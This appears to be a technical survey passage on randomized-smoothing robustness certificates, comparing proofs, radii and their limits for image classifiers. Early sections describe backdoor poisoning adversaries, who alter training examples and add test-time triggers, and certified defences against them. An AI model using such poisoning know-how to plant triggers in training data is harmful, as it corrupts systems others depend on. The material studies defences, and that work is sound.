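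The combined curve also gives the bound from the second proof of the greedy rule. If δ(μ) is the curve's value for the multiple 1/μ, the perturbed vote for A is at least μ(p − δ(μ)) for every μ > 0. The largest of these bounds is A's floor. The same formula gives a floor for the combined vote of all labels other than the strongest rival, and the prediction is certified if the two floors add up to more than 1.

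The paper applies this to two training methods. One, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each. In a simple version with 100 parts, the procedure picks one of the models at random, and an adversary who adds ten training examples can affect at most ten parts. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 on the test input and a vote of 0.9, the certified ℓ2 radius for the trigger is 0.540, compared with 0.641 without poisoning.

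The other method is DP-SGD, which limits how far any one example can influence a training step and adds Gaussian noise to each step. For DP-SGD, the paper derives tight guarantees for added and removed examples and reports better results than an earlier certificate. It checks each combination of additions and removals separately because a single curve for all of them would give a weaker guarantee. The experiments cover MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are small enough to make repeated training practical.

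*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) describes the adversary by four limits: the number of poisoned training examples, the change to the features of each, the change to the label of each, and the change to the test input. The adversary may replace training examples but not add or delete them. The defence draws a random subset of the training data, adds noise to its features and labels, and adds noise to the test input. The method certifies a region of combinations of the four limits rather than a single radius, because tolerating a larger trigger usually means tolerating less poisoned training data.

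Rose and Oprea consider ranking by likelihood ratio impractical for such general noise. With 60,000 examples and 100 draws, there are about 10^478 possible sequences of draws, and the distribution of noisy training sets is a mixture over all of them. They instead compare the clean and poisoned versions of each sequence, group sequences with the same bound on the difference, and average these bounds. For the 300 altered bits in the BagFlip example, the average loss of vote is 0.239, so the vote must exceed 0.739, exactly the same threshold the ratio regions gave.

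The averaging also works for continuous noise. Rose and Oprea report the first certificates for bagging with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise when the adversary's changes to each example are limited in an ℓp norm. Suppose each bag has 100 draws from 60,000 examples, the noise is Gaussian with σ = 1, and the adversary moves each of 300 examples by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 without changing the labels. A vote above 0.586 is then enough for a certificate. If the adversary also moves the test input by 0.5, the vote must be above 0.735.

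*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise to the features of the entire training set, without bagging. The same 300 small changes then amount to a single perturbation of length 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7, even before the trigger is counted. Certifying them would require a vote above Φ(8.7), which no feasible number of training runs could establish.

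## What tightness means and how extra information enlarges the certificate

The likelihood-ratio certificate uses only one fact about the base classifier, its vote probability, and no method can get a larger guarantee from that fact alone. A particular network may be much more robust than its certificate shows, because the certificate has to hold for every classifier with the same vote probability.

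### No larger radius from the votes

Cohen and colleagues state tightness as a theorem about Gaussian noise. If we know only that A's vote is at least p and every rival's is at most q, with p + q ≤ 1, the certified radius is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier satisfies these bounds and makes the smoothed classifier return a different label. With two classes, this classifier is the worst-case half-space for that perturbation. We call the certificate black-box tight because nobody can use these bounds alone to extend it beyond the ball of radius R in any direction.

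The condition p + q ≤ 1 matters when a program estimates the two votes separately. With a lower bound of 0.7 for A and an upper bound of 0.4 for a rival, the formula gives a radius of 0.39σ. But if A has at least 0.7, the rival has at most 0.3, and using q = 0.3 raises the radius to 0.52σ.

### How far a real classifier exceeds its certificate

Exhaustive search can measure what the certificate misses on small inputs. Lee and colleagues tried every one- and two-pixel change to their black-and-white MNIST digits. Each digit has 784 one-pixel changes and 306,936 two-pixel changes. Three-pixel changes would add another 80 million.

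| Changed pixels | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

At two pixels, the certificate did not cover 22.6% of digits, but the classifier labelled about two-thirds of those correctly under every possible change.

They also studied decision trees that test each input bit at most once. At each test, the noise keeps the bit with probability α and flips it with probability 1 − α, which sends the noisy copy down the other branch. Working up from the leaves gives the exact vote without sampling. Changing an input bit swaps these probabilities only where the tree tests that bit. Changes in one branch do not affect the other, so dynamic programming can divide a budget of r changes between the branches and find the exact worst case.

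For example, let α = 0.8 and let the input be 000. The tree tests the second bit if the first bit is 0 and the third bit otherwise, then returns A if that bit is 0. A's vote is 0.8. Changing the first bit leaves the vote at 0.8, changing the third lowers it to 0.68, and changing the second lowers it to 0.32. The exact floor for one change is therefore 0.32, whereas greedy labelling gives 0.20. A tree that tests only one bit would reach 0.20.

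Lee and colleagues trained such a tree on Bace, a set of molecules each described by 1,024 bits that record chemical substructures. On average, the exact floor was 0.358 higher than the greedy one for one changed bit and 0.402 higher for two. A prediction needs only half the vote to be certified, so differences this large can determine whether it gets a certificate.

### Large images and the ℓ∞ distance

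The gap can be especially wide for ℓ∞ distance, where an adversary may change every pixel by a small amount. Changing all d coordinates by r moves the input an ℓ2 distance of r√d, so a Gaussian ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. With σ = 0.5, this gives the following radii, in brightness steps of 1/255.

| Images | Coordinates | Vote of 0.9 | All of 100,000 copies labelled A |
|---|---|---|---|
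| MNIST | 784 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Certifying eight steps on ImageNet would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even if every copy received the same label, σ would have to be about 3.2, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Several papers from 2020 examined whether another kind of noise could avoid this. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied a broad class of noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. They proved that the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p, here the norm's index and not the vote, is above 2. For ℓ∞ this rate is 1/√d, which Gaussian noise achieves. Noise spread evenly over a cube does worse for ℓ∞, with a radius that shrinks as 1/d.

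Yang and colleagues extended the limit to more kinds of noise. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) studied the problem in terms of accuracy. They found that certifying high-dimensional images requires noise with such a large variance that the classifier becomes trivial, according to the summary in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022).

How serious this is depends on how much noise an image can tolerate, and Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more. If we double an image's width and height by repeating each pixel four times, averaging each group of four pixels cuts the noise in half, so σ can double without hiding more of the picture. The ℓ2 radius then doubles along with √d, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Real high-resolution photographs also contain fine detail that averaging would destroy, so they fall somewhere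 between this case and one where σ stays fixed.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a related ℓ2 bound from Wu and colleagues (2021) for continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. The bound limits the certified radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds slightly more than a share p of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the limit is roughly 5σ at any dimension. The 2024 paper concludes that the certified radius diminishes as d grows, but the limit shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed while the number of pixels grows.

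All these results limit the radius that can be certified from the vote, and a smoothed classifier may be far more robust in ℓ∞ than its certificate shows. Suppose the base classifier returns A exactly when one particular pixel of an MNIST digit is below a cut-off. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 0.9, that pixel has to move by 0.641 to change the smoothed prediction, so the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.641. The certified radius is 0.023, because a classifier with the same vote could depend equally on all 784 pixels.

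### The rule for two measurements

A second measurement rules out some of the classifiers that share the observed vote. Suppose we also measure how often the base classifier returns A under a second noise distribution around the clean input. Call this second vote p₂. For an outcome z, let a(z) be its clean probability, b(z) its perturbed probability and c(z) its probability under the second noise. The minimisation gains one constraint:

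minimise Σ h(z)b(z)

subject to Σ h(z)a(z) = p and Σ h(z)c(z) = p₂, with 0 ≤ h(z) ≤ 1.

The price argument behind the second proof of greedy labelling still works, with a price for each constraint. For any numbers μ and ν, every classifier that has both votes has the perturbed vote

μp + νp₂ + Σ h(z)(b(z) − μa(z) − νc(z)).

The sum is lowest when A covers the outcomes with a negative bracket, which are those where

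μ · a(z)/b(z) + ν · c(z)/b(z) > 1.

A weighted combination of two likelihood ratios replaces the single ratio. The right weights give the resulting classifier both measured votes, after splitting outcomes that score exactly 1 if necessary. Setting ν = 0 gives the single-ratio rule.

In the five-outcome example, a clean vote of 0.86 gives a floor of 0.475, just too low for a certificate. The classifier that reaches this floor labels outcomes 1 to 3 and a tenth of outcome 4 as A. Its vote under the second noise in the table below would be 0.72, so if the real base classifier has a vote of 0.76 under that noise, the two classifiers must be different. With this extra information, the weights are μ = 0.25 and ν = 1.125.

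| Outcome | Clean | Second noise | Perturbed | Combined score | Share labelled A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 4.94 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.78 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0 |

The new worst-case classifier has a clean vote of 0.86, a second vote of 0.76 and a perturbed vote of 0.52, so the prediction now has a certificate.

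Each further measurement of this kind adds a weighted term. The general rule is the generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Chernoff and Scheffé published in 1952. With exact measurements, an extra constraint cannot lower the floor, because it can only remove candidates.

The extra information also makes the certificate harder to compute. The order of the outcomes now depends on the weights, which depend on the measured votes, so a program has to search for the weights. A weight can also be negative, so the floor can fall when one vote rises and the other stays fixed. Lower estimates of the votes are then no longer safe to use alone, and the program needs upper estimates too.

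### Votes under a second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turned this rule into a working certificate. The deployed classifier still predicts by a vote under the original noise, and the second noise is used only to certify it. In one version, the second noise is the original noise restricted to a ball around x.

With this choice, c(z) is a constant multiple of a(z) inside the ball and zero outside it. The weighted combination is therefore a multiple of the ordinary likelihood ratio in each region, and the worst-case classifier uses one cut-off inside the ball and another outside. If the ball holds a share m of the original noise, then mp₂ of A's clean vote comes from inside it and p − mp₂ from outside. Greedy labelling handles each part separately.

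With two classes, one second noise distribution is in principle enough to make the certificate equal the smoothed classifier's true robust radius, provided it covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns A. Choosing that distribution requires already knowing the region, so Li and colleagues also prove a result under a weaker assumption. They assume that the base classifier returns the right label for all noise up to some length, and that a fixed share of Gaussian noise falls within that length. When the input dimension d is large enough, their method then certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d, or an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which does not depend on d. For an ImageNet picture the ℓ2 radius would be 7.8σ, about twice the 3.81σ maximum that ordinary Gaussian smoothing can certify with 100,000 noisy copies.

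How much the second vote adds depends on the kind of noise. The length of Gaussian noise on an ImageNet picture varies by only about 0.2%, so a ball around x contains either almost all of the noisy samples or almost none, and the second vote adds little. Li and colleagues use generalised Gaussian noise with the same average squared length, but its length varies much more. In their ImageNet setting, it typically lies between about 0.7 and 1.2 times σ√d.

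The assumption seems roughly true of some networks. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* reports that, for most of the 89 ImageNet pictures tested, the network was almost always right for noise up to a certain length and almost always wrong beyond it. But sampling can establish only that p₂ is close to 1, and in the paper's simulations this uncertainty quickly suppressed the growth with √d.

The measured gains are moderate. The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2 for networks trained on noisy images, with the same noise for both certificates.

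| Images | One vote | Two votes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 13.7% | 18.7% |

Across three datasets and three training methods, the average certified radius at σ = 1 rose by 3.6% to 10.8%. Li and colleagues needed no extra samples because they split the usual 100,000 copies equally between the two noises. A later version of the survey *SoK* (2020) applies the method to ℓ∞ distance on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and also reports tighter certificates than one vote gives.

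Li and colleagues acknowledge that, despite these gains, ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training and a certificate from one vote does as well or slightly better. They suspect training is the obstacle. On an ImageNet network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise, the second vote roughly doubled the certified radius. Networks trained on the generalised noise had larger certificates from one vote, but they separated short noise from long noise less sharply, so the second vote provided less information.

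### The slope of the vote

In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) measure how fast A's vote changes as the input moves away from x. For Gaussian noise, this gradient is another weighted sum of the labels of noisy copies, so the two-constraint rule applies.

Let s be the position of a noisy copy along the perturbation and r the perturbation's length, both in multiples of σ. The ratio of perturbed to clean density is exp(rs − r²/2). The worst-case classifier returns A where this ratio is below μ + νs. An exponential curve lies below a straight line only between the points where they cross, so A now covers a band between two parallel hyperplanes. The band becomes a half-space again in the limit as one edge moves to infinity.

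The half-space is the classifier with the steepest possible slope for its vote. If the measured slope is smaller, the half-space is ruled out and the ℓ2 radius increases. A slope of zero gives the largest increase, and the radius then depends only on the vote.

| Vote probability | Radius from the vote alone | Radius if the slope is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
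| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

So even perfect knowledge of the slope adds little when the vote is already high. In the experiments, the ℓ2 gains were marginal.

A steep slope is useful for other distances because it shows which direction is dangerous. If the slope is the largest possible for the vote, the base classifier must be a half-space, and only movement towards its boundary can change the prediction. For the classifier that depends on one pixel, using the gradient would raise the certified ℓ∞ radius from 0.023 to the true value of 0.641.

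This method needs too many noisy copies of each image to be practical for ℓ∞. Estimating the whole gradient would take about 10 billion copies of a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion of an ImageNet one. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 distance, Mohapatra and colleagues need only the gradient's ℓ2 length and its largest entry, which take far fewer copies to estimate. They used 200,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet. This substantially improved certified accuracy for ℓ1 distance and for perturbations of the red channel alone, although uniform noise remained better for ℓ1. The ℓ∞ certificate requires the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, and estimating that sum takes a number of copies proportional to d. With 4 million copies, the ℓ∞ gain on CIFAR-10 was still small.

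Curvature and higher derivatives add further constraints. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that all the derivatives at x together determine a Gaussian-smoothed vote everywhere, so the dimension limits cannot apply to a certificate that uses them all. But such a certificate requires infinitely many measurements.

### Confidence scores

Some smoothed classifiers average the network's confidence in each label instead of counting votes. Kumar and colleagues certified such averages in another paper of 2020, using how often the score exceeds each threshold t. For a fixed t, checking whether the score for A exceeds t gives a yes-or-no classifier. If the score exceeds t with probability p_t at the clean input, it does so with probability at least ρ(p_t) at the perturbed input. Averaging ρ(p_t) over all t from 0 to 1 gives a lower bound on the mean score at the perturbed input. Because ρ gets steeper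 as its argument rises, this bound is at least as high as ρ of the clean mean score, the bound we would get from the mean alone.

Suppose the score for A is 0.6 on half the noisy copies and 1 on the other half, so the mean is 0.8. For a Gaussian perturbation of length 0.5σ, the mean alone gives a lower bound of 0.63 on the perturbed input's mean score, while the full distribution of scores gives 0.72. Using the full distribution requires no extra noisy copies, since the ones used to compute the mean already supply all the scores.

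For classification, voting may do even better. In this example, A has the highest score on every copy, so its vote is 1 both before and after the perturbation. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* argues more generally that giving the predicted label full confidence only enlarges the radius of a usable classifier. Scores are more useful when the output is a number, as in locating objects in a picture.

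### Many noises at once

Ettedgui and colleagues argue that the dimension limits come from measuring the base classifier with the same noise that the smoothed classifier uses. For example, with noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, p = 0.9 and a move of 0.3, the floor is 0.75, because the vote gives no information about labels beyond 1. Suppose we also sample evenly between −1.3 and 1.3, and A again has a vote of 0.9. Numbers labelled A then cover a length of 2.34 in the wider interval and 1.8 in the narrower one, so they cover 0.54 of the 0.6 that the wider interval adds. Other labels can therefore cover a length of at most 0.06 between 1 and 1.3, which raises the floor to 0.87.

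The labels a classifier gives to points outside the range of the noise matter much more in high dimensions. If the noise is uniform over a ball and the perturbation is one-tenth of the ball's radius, the balls around x and x′ share 92.5% of their volume in three dimensions but only about 16% in 784. A base classifier that returned A everywhere would have a perturbed vote of 1, but its vote at x would guarantee only about 0.16. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that this shortfall can approach 1 as the dimension grows. In their analysis, the rival label occupies a cone with its tip at x, and the shortfall is larger when the cone is narrower.

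They looked for signs of this problem in three CIFAR-10 networks. If the one-vote certificate is the best possible for an image, A's vote must fall as the noise widens. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the vote rose when the noise radius increased by 0.05. This suggests many certificates are too low but does not show by how much. The votes are also estimates, so if such a small increase barely changes the true vote, chance alone would make the estimate rise about half the time.

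Their general result is that enough noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true floor. The proof divides the space into small cubes and samples in each one, so the number of noise distributions grows exponentially with the dimension. Splitting each pixel's range into just two parts would require about 10^236 of them for an MNIST digit. Far fewer are needed if the shape of the decision boundary is known. For example, if the boundary is a cone with its tip at x, two noise distributions of different widths are enough to find its angle and hence the exact floor.

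For general boundaries, the remaining difficulty is finding the weights. With n uniform noises, there are at most 2^n candidate worst-case regions to check, and with Gaussian noises, the necessary integrals reduce to two dimensions. Ettedgui and colleagues did not build a working certificate, so their method's gain and the number of samples it needs are unmeasured.

The gains in the ImageNet certificates of 2025 and 2026 come from higher votes, adapted noise or approximations. Therefore, none of these certificates narrows the gap between the black-box bound and a network's true robustness while keeping an equally strong guarantee.

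## Other ways to certify the same smoothed classifier

Because the greedy certificate is black-box tight, no other proof from the same votes can certify a larger radius. Some alternatives are still useful because they handle noise whose likelihood-ratio regions are hard to compute, or noise that a program adds in several steps. The example used to compare them has Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, two classes and a vote of 0.9 for A, which gives an exact ℓ2 radius of 0.641.

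### One inequality from differential privacy

Noise is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the inputs x and x′ if every set S of outcomes satisfies

Pr[φ(x′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[φ(x) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with x and x′ exchanged. Lecuyer and colleagues apply this to the sets of noisy copies that receive each label. A's vote at x′ is then at least e^(−ε)(p − δ), and a rival with clean vote q has at most e^ε·q + δ. A therefore wins at x′ if

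p > e^(2ε)·q + (1 + e^ε)·δ.

To find δ they use a textbook formula for Gaussian noise, δ = 1.25·exp(−σ²ε²/(2r²)), which holds for ε up to 1 and a perturbation of length r. Cohen and colleagues solve for r in an appendix and get the radius

σε / √(2 ln(1.25(1 + e^ε)/(p − e^(2ε)q))),

where ε can take whichever permitted value makes the result largest. In the example the best ε is about 0.94, and the radius is 0.195.

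Most of the loss comes from the textbook formula, which gives δ = 0.069 at that radius and ε, about forty times the true value of 0.0016. With exact values of δ, the same test would certify a radius of 0.524. The rest comes from using one ε to bound both labels. With two classes, the test only needs to keep the rival label's vote below one half, and a single inequality can do this exactly. At distance 0.641, the multiple e^ε = 2.27 has an exact δ of 0.273, so the rival's vote is at most 2.27 × 0.1 + 0.273 = 0.5.

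### An average power of the likelihood ratio

In 2018 Li and colleagues replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, the divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

D_α(Q‖P) = ln(average under P of (Q/P)^α) / (α − 1).

The proof relies on the fact that applying the same function to two random outcomes cannot increase the divergence between their distributions (the data processing inequality). The base classifier is such a function, so the votes at x′ and x cannot diverge by more than the noise distributions do. For Gaussian noise, that limit is αr²/(2σ²).

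Now suppose the perturbation has lowered A's vote from 0.9 to a tie. At order 1.5 the divergence of an even split from a vote of 0.9 to 0.1 is 0.80, while the noise allows only 3r². A tie is therefore impossible for r below 0.516, and no other order above 1 does noticeably better. With more than two labels, the radius is the largest value over α of

√(−(2σ²/α) · ln(1 − p − q + 2M)), where M = (½(p^(1−α) + q^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)).

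Cohen and colleagues' appendix restates this formula with the last exponent misprinted as 1 − α.

The bound is loose because a label carries less information than the noisy copy it came from. Labelling preserves the whole divergence only if all outcomes with the same label have the same likelihood ratio, and the worst-case half-space gives the same label to outcomes with very different ratios. At distance 0.641, the divergence of order 1.5 is 1.23 between the noise distributions but only 0.80 between the distributions of the half-space's votes.

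With Laplace noise and ℓ1 distance, the same approach can give the exact radius. As the order goes to infinity, the divergence depends only on the largest ratio of perturbed to clean probability, e^(r/b), where b is the scale of the noise. Li and colleagues obtain the radius −b·ln(1 − p + q), which equals the exact radius when there are two classes. The worst-case classifier returns a label other than A only on one end of the line, where every outcome has that largest ratio, so the other ratios don't affect the radius.

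### Other divergences, and a family that loses nothing

*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) generalises this method. An f-divergence is the average, over the clean noise, of a convex function f of the ratio of perturbed to clean probability, with f(1) = 0. The framework first finds a limit τ on the divergence that holds for every permitted x′. It then replaces the actual perturbed distributions with the set of all distributions whose divergence from the clean one is at most τ.

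The remaining problem has three unknowns, whatever the size of the input: the perturbed votes for A, for its strongest rival and for all other labels together. The program minimises A's lead over the rival while keeping the divergence between the perturbed and clean votes within τ. According to Rose and Oprea's theorem, this test is exact for the enlarged set of distributions. Any loss comes from enlarging the set to include distributions that no shifted Gaussian could match.

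How much is lost depends on f. In the example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the limit of the Rényi divergence at order 1, gives a radius of 0.505, and the squared Hellinger distance gives 0.472. *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) also studies how the choice of divergence affects the guarantee.

Hockey-stick divergences recover the exact answer. For a multiple m, write H(m) for the largest amount by which any event's perturbed probability exceeds m times its clean probability. (For m below 1, the standard definition subtracts 1 − m.) The graph of max(u − m, 0), which is flat and then rises, gives the family its name. All labels other than A together have a clean vote of 1 − p, so their perturbed vote is at most

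m(1 − p) + H(m).

In the five-outcome example with p = 0.90 and m = 2.5, H(m) is 0.175, so the other labels together have probability at most 2.5 × 0.10 + 0.175 = 0.425. A therefore has at least 0.575, which is the greedy value. This is the same argument as in the second proof of the greedy rule, with m as the multiplier.

The multiple m that gives the tightest bound depends on the vote. For Gaussian noise at distance 0.641, the bound on the other labels is 0.578 with m = 1, 0.5 with m = 2.27 and 0.625 with m = 5. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that two well-chosen multiples are always enough, one for A and one for its rival. The certificate depends on the likelihood ratios only through the whole curve H, which a single number such as a Rényi divergence summarizes.

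This formulation is easier to use than a ranking when the noise is a mixture of many distributions, because the divergence of a mixture is at most the average divergence of its parts. Rose and Oprea's certificates for poisoned training data depend on that property.

### A limit on how fast the vote can change

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) proves the Gaussian radius without comparing two distant distributions. Let h(z) be any score between 0 and 1 for a noisy copy z, and let s(x) be its average over the noise around x. If h is 1 when the base classifier returns A and 0 otherwise, then s(x) is A's vote. The proof shows that Φ⁻¹(s(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most r/σ when the input moves a distance r.

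1. The slope of s in a given direction is 1/σ times the average of h multiplied by the noise's position in that direction, measured in standard deviations.
2. Among all scores with average p, the slope is greatest when h is 1 on one side of a hyperplane and 0 on the other. Any other score can be improved by moving weight further along the direction while keeping the average at p. This is the exchange argument again.
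3. That greatest slope is d/σ, where d is the height of the standard bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p). The function Φ⁻¹ rises at a rate of 1/d at p, so the heights cancel and leave a slope of at most 1/σ.

In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and each unit of distance can lower it by at most 2, so reaching zero, where the vote is one half, takes a distance of at least 0.641. With several labels, A's value can fall by r/σ while another label's rises by r/σ, which gives Cohen and colleagues' multi-class radius.

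The rescaling by Φ⁻¹ is essential. Salman and colleagues also prove that the unscaled average has a slope of at most √(2/π), about 0.80, when σ = 1. Their proof uses only the fact that |h| is at most 1, so subtracting ½ from every score halves the limit to 0.40 without changing the slope. With σ = 0.5, the vote can then fall by at most 0.80 per unit of distance, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 takes a distance of at least 0.501. This bound is too pessimistic because a vote can fall that fast only when it is close to one half.

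A proof of this kind compares only noise distributions an infinitesimal step apart. For Gaussian noise, adding up the steps gives the same radius as comparing the two ends directly, because the same half-space is the worst case at every step. Other noise can have a different worst case at each step, and the radius may then be smaller than a direct comparison would give.

### The radii compared

The table gives the ℓ2 radius for each proof with σ = 0.5 and two classes.

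| Proof | What it uses from the two noise distributions | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | One privacy inequality with the textbook δ | 0.195 | 0.277 |
| Unscaled slope | The steepest possible change in any vote | 0.501 | 0.614 |
| Li and colleagues | The average of one power of the ratio | 0.516 | 0.954 |
| Hockey-stick with m = 1 | The probability not in common | 0.524 | 0.659 |
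| Hockey-stick with the best m | The excess over one well-chosen multiple | 0.641 | 1.163 |
| Slope of Φ⁻¹ | The steepest change possible at each vote | 0.641 | 1.163 |
| Greedy labelling | The order of the likelihood ratios | 0.641 | 1.163 |

All seven rows use the same network, noise and votes, so a better proof enlarges the certified radius without reducing accuracy or requiring more samples. At the Rényi radius of 0.516, even the worst-case classifier gives A about 60% of the vote.

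The radii from the looser proofs also change differently as the vote becomes more confident. Lecuyer and colleagues' radius cannot exceed 0.285 even with a unanimous vote, because the textbook formula stops at ε = 1. The radius based on the probability mass that the two distributions do not share is at most 0.674. The Rényi radius has no upper limit, so it overtakes this second radius and is much larger at p = 0.99.

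### Trade-off functions and noise added in steps

For one pair of inputs, the trade-off function (the curve of lowest type II error rates) equals ρ(p) at a type I error rate of t = 1 − p, so its graph is the graph of ρ reversed from left to right. Noise satisfies f-differential privacy over a neighbourhood if the trade-off function of every pair (x, x′) in it lies on or above a chosen curve f. A's vote at any such x′ is then at least f(1 − p). For Gaussian noise and perturbations up to length r,

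f(t) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − t) − r/σ).

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* credits Lyu and colleagues (2024) with the link to certification. It points out that the link mostly restates the original problem, because finding f still requires the Neyman–Pearson lemma or an equivalent.

The advantage is that privacy theory has rules for combining curves. Suppose a program takes two noisy looks at the same input, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Together they are as informative as one look for which r/σ is replaced by

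√((r/σ₁)² + (r/σ₂)²).

The second look may depend on the result of the first, as long as its curve is good enough for every possible first result. For a given first result, x and x′ go through the same second step, so the dependence does not help to tell them apart.

Lyu and colleagues' adaptive smoothing splits a fixed noise budget between two stages in this way, for ℓ∞ distance. A CIFAR-10 example shows how the second stage can help. If every pixel value may change by 2/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of up to 0.435, and with a vote of 0.9 a single stage needs σ of at least 0.339. Suppose instead that a first stage uses σ₁ = 0.7, and the program then keeps only the half of the pixel values that seem most relevant. The perturbation of that half has a length of at most 0.307, so σ₂ = 0.275 is enough for the same certificate, and the second stage adds less noise to the relevant values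 than a single stage would.

An adversary with an ℓ2 budget could put the whole perturbation into the chosen half, and the saving would disappear. Sun and colleagues therefore note that the scheme does not extend to ℓ2 distance. They also find that it does not adapt enough from one input to another.

The simple rule works when all the steps add Gaussian noise. When the steps are of different kinds, the backdoor paper finds no practical way to combine trade-off functions directly, so it uses privacy profiles instead.

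A single curve for a whole neighbourhood can also be weaker than separate curves for its parts, because trade-off functions must be convex and the minimum of several convex curves may not be. For example, suppose an adversary may change one bit under the earlier noise, which only deletes ones, each with probability 0.8. A's floor is 0.8p for an addition and 1.25p − 0.25 for a deletion (or zero when p is below 0.2). Checking the two cases separately certifies any vote above 0.625. The highest convex curve below both floors is p − 0.2, which certifies only votes above 0.70.

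### Why the noise level cannot follow the input freely

Some images tolerate much more noise than others. An image whose top class keeps 0.95 of the vote at σ = 1 has a certified radius of 1.64. At σ = 0.25, its certified radius could not exceed 0.95, even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label. Another image might have a vote share of 0.99 at σ = 0.25, for a radius of 0.58, but lose its majority at σ = 1. The obvious remedy is to choose a separate σ(x) for each input x.

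But in high dimensions the length of the noise reveals its strength, so σ(x) and σ(x′) can differ only slightly. We can calculate how much variation this permits in the most favourable case, where x′ is practically equal to x and only σ has increased. The likelihood ratio then depends only on the length of the noise, and the worst-case classifier returns A when the noise is short. In d dimensions the squared length has mean dσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2d). Setting the clean vote to p and the perturbed vote to one half shows that σ can rise by a fraction of about

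Φ⁻¹(p)/√(2d)

before A can lose its majority.

| Images | Vote of 0.9 | Vote of 0.99 | All of 100,000 copies labelled A |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.3% | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.23% | 0.42% | 0.70% |

For a CIFAR-10 image with a vote of 0.9, σ could rise from 0.5 to at most 0.508. At that limit, the certificate allows no change to the image itself, so a useful certificate needs σ to vary even less. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, Súkeník and colleagues (2022) concluded more generally that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma cannot allow a reasonably flexible σ(x).

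A better proof from the same vote would not remove the limit, because a base classifier that returns A only when the noise vector is short can produce the observed vote at x and still lose its majority when σ rises. Keeping σ constant within the neighbourhood avoids the problem.

### Certifying the noise level separately

Earlier methods kept σ constant within stored regions around inputs the system had already seen. The answer for one test image could depend on which images came before it, and the system could not process test images in parallel. Sun and colleagues avoid this by certifying the choice of σ with a second smoothed classifier, which they call the variance estimator.

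Their proof uses the Lipschitz property of Φ⁻¹, which they present as their way around the limit on Neyman–Pearson proofs. But the local constancy of σ already removes that limit. Once σ(x′) equals σ(x), greedy labelling compares two Gaussians of the same width and gives the same radius, so either proof can supply the certificate.

The variance estimator's labels are the candidate noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. It uses a fixed noise level at least as large as the largest candidate, so that its radius is less likely to limit the final one. If it uses σ = 1 and selects 0.5 with a vote of 0.8, the selection is certified within a radius of 0.84. If the main classifier then has a vote of 0.99 at σ = 0.5, its radius is 1.16, and the final radius is the smaller of the two, 0.84.

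Each of the two certificates can fail by sampling error, so each gets half of the permitted error probability. With 10,000 copies and a total error probability of 0.001, this lowers the largest certifiable radius only slightly, from 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

Training the estimator requires knowing which noise level σ suits each training image. Sun and colleagues certify every image at every candidate level, using only 100 noisy copies each time, and train the estimator to select levels with larger radii. A wrong choice matters little if the radii are similar, so the training targets also give some weight to the other levels. They then fine-tune the main classifier on the noise levels that the estimator selects.

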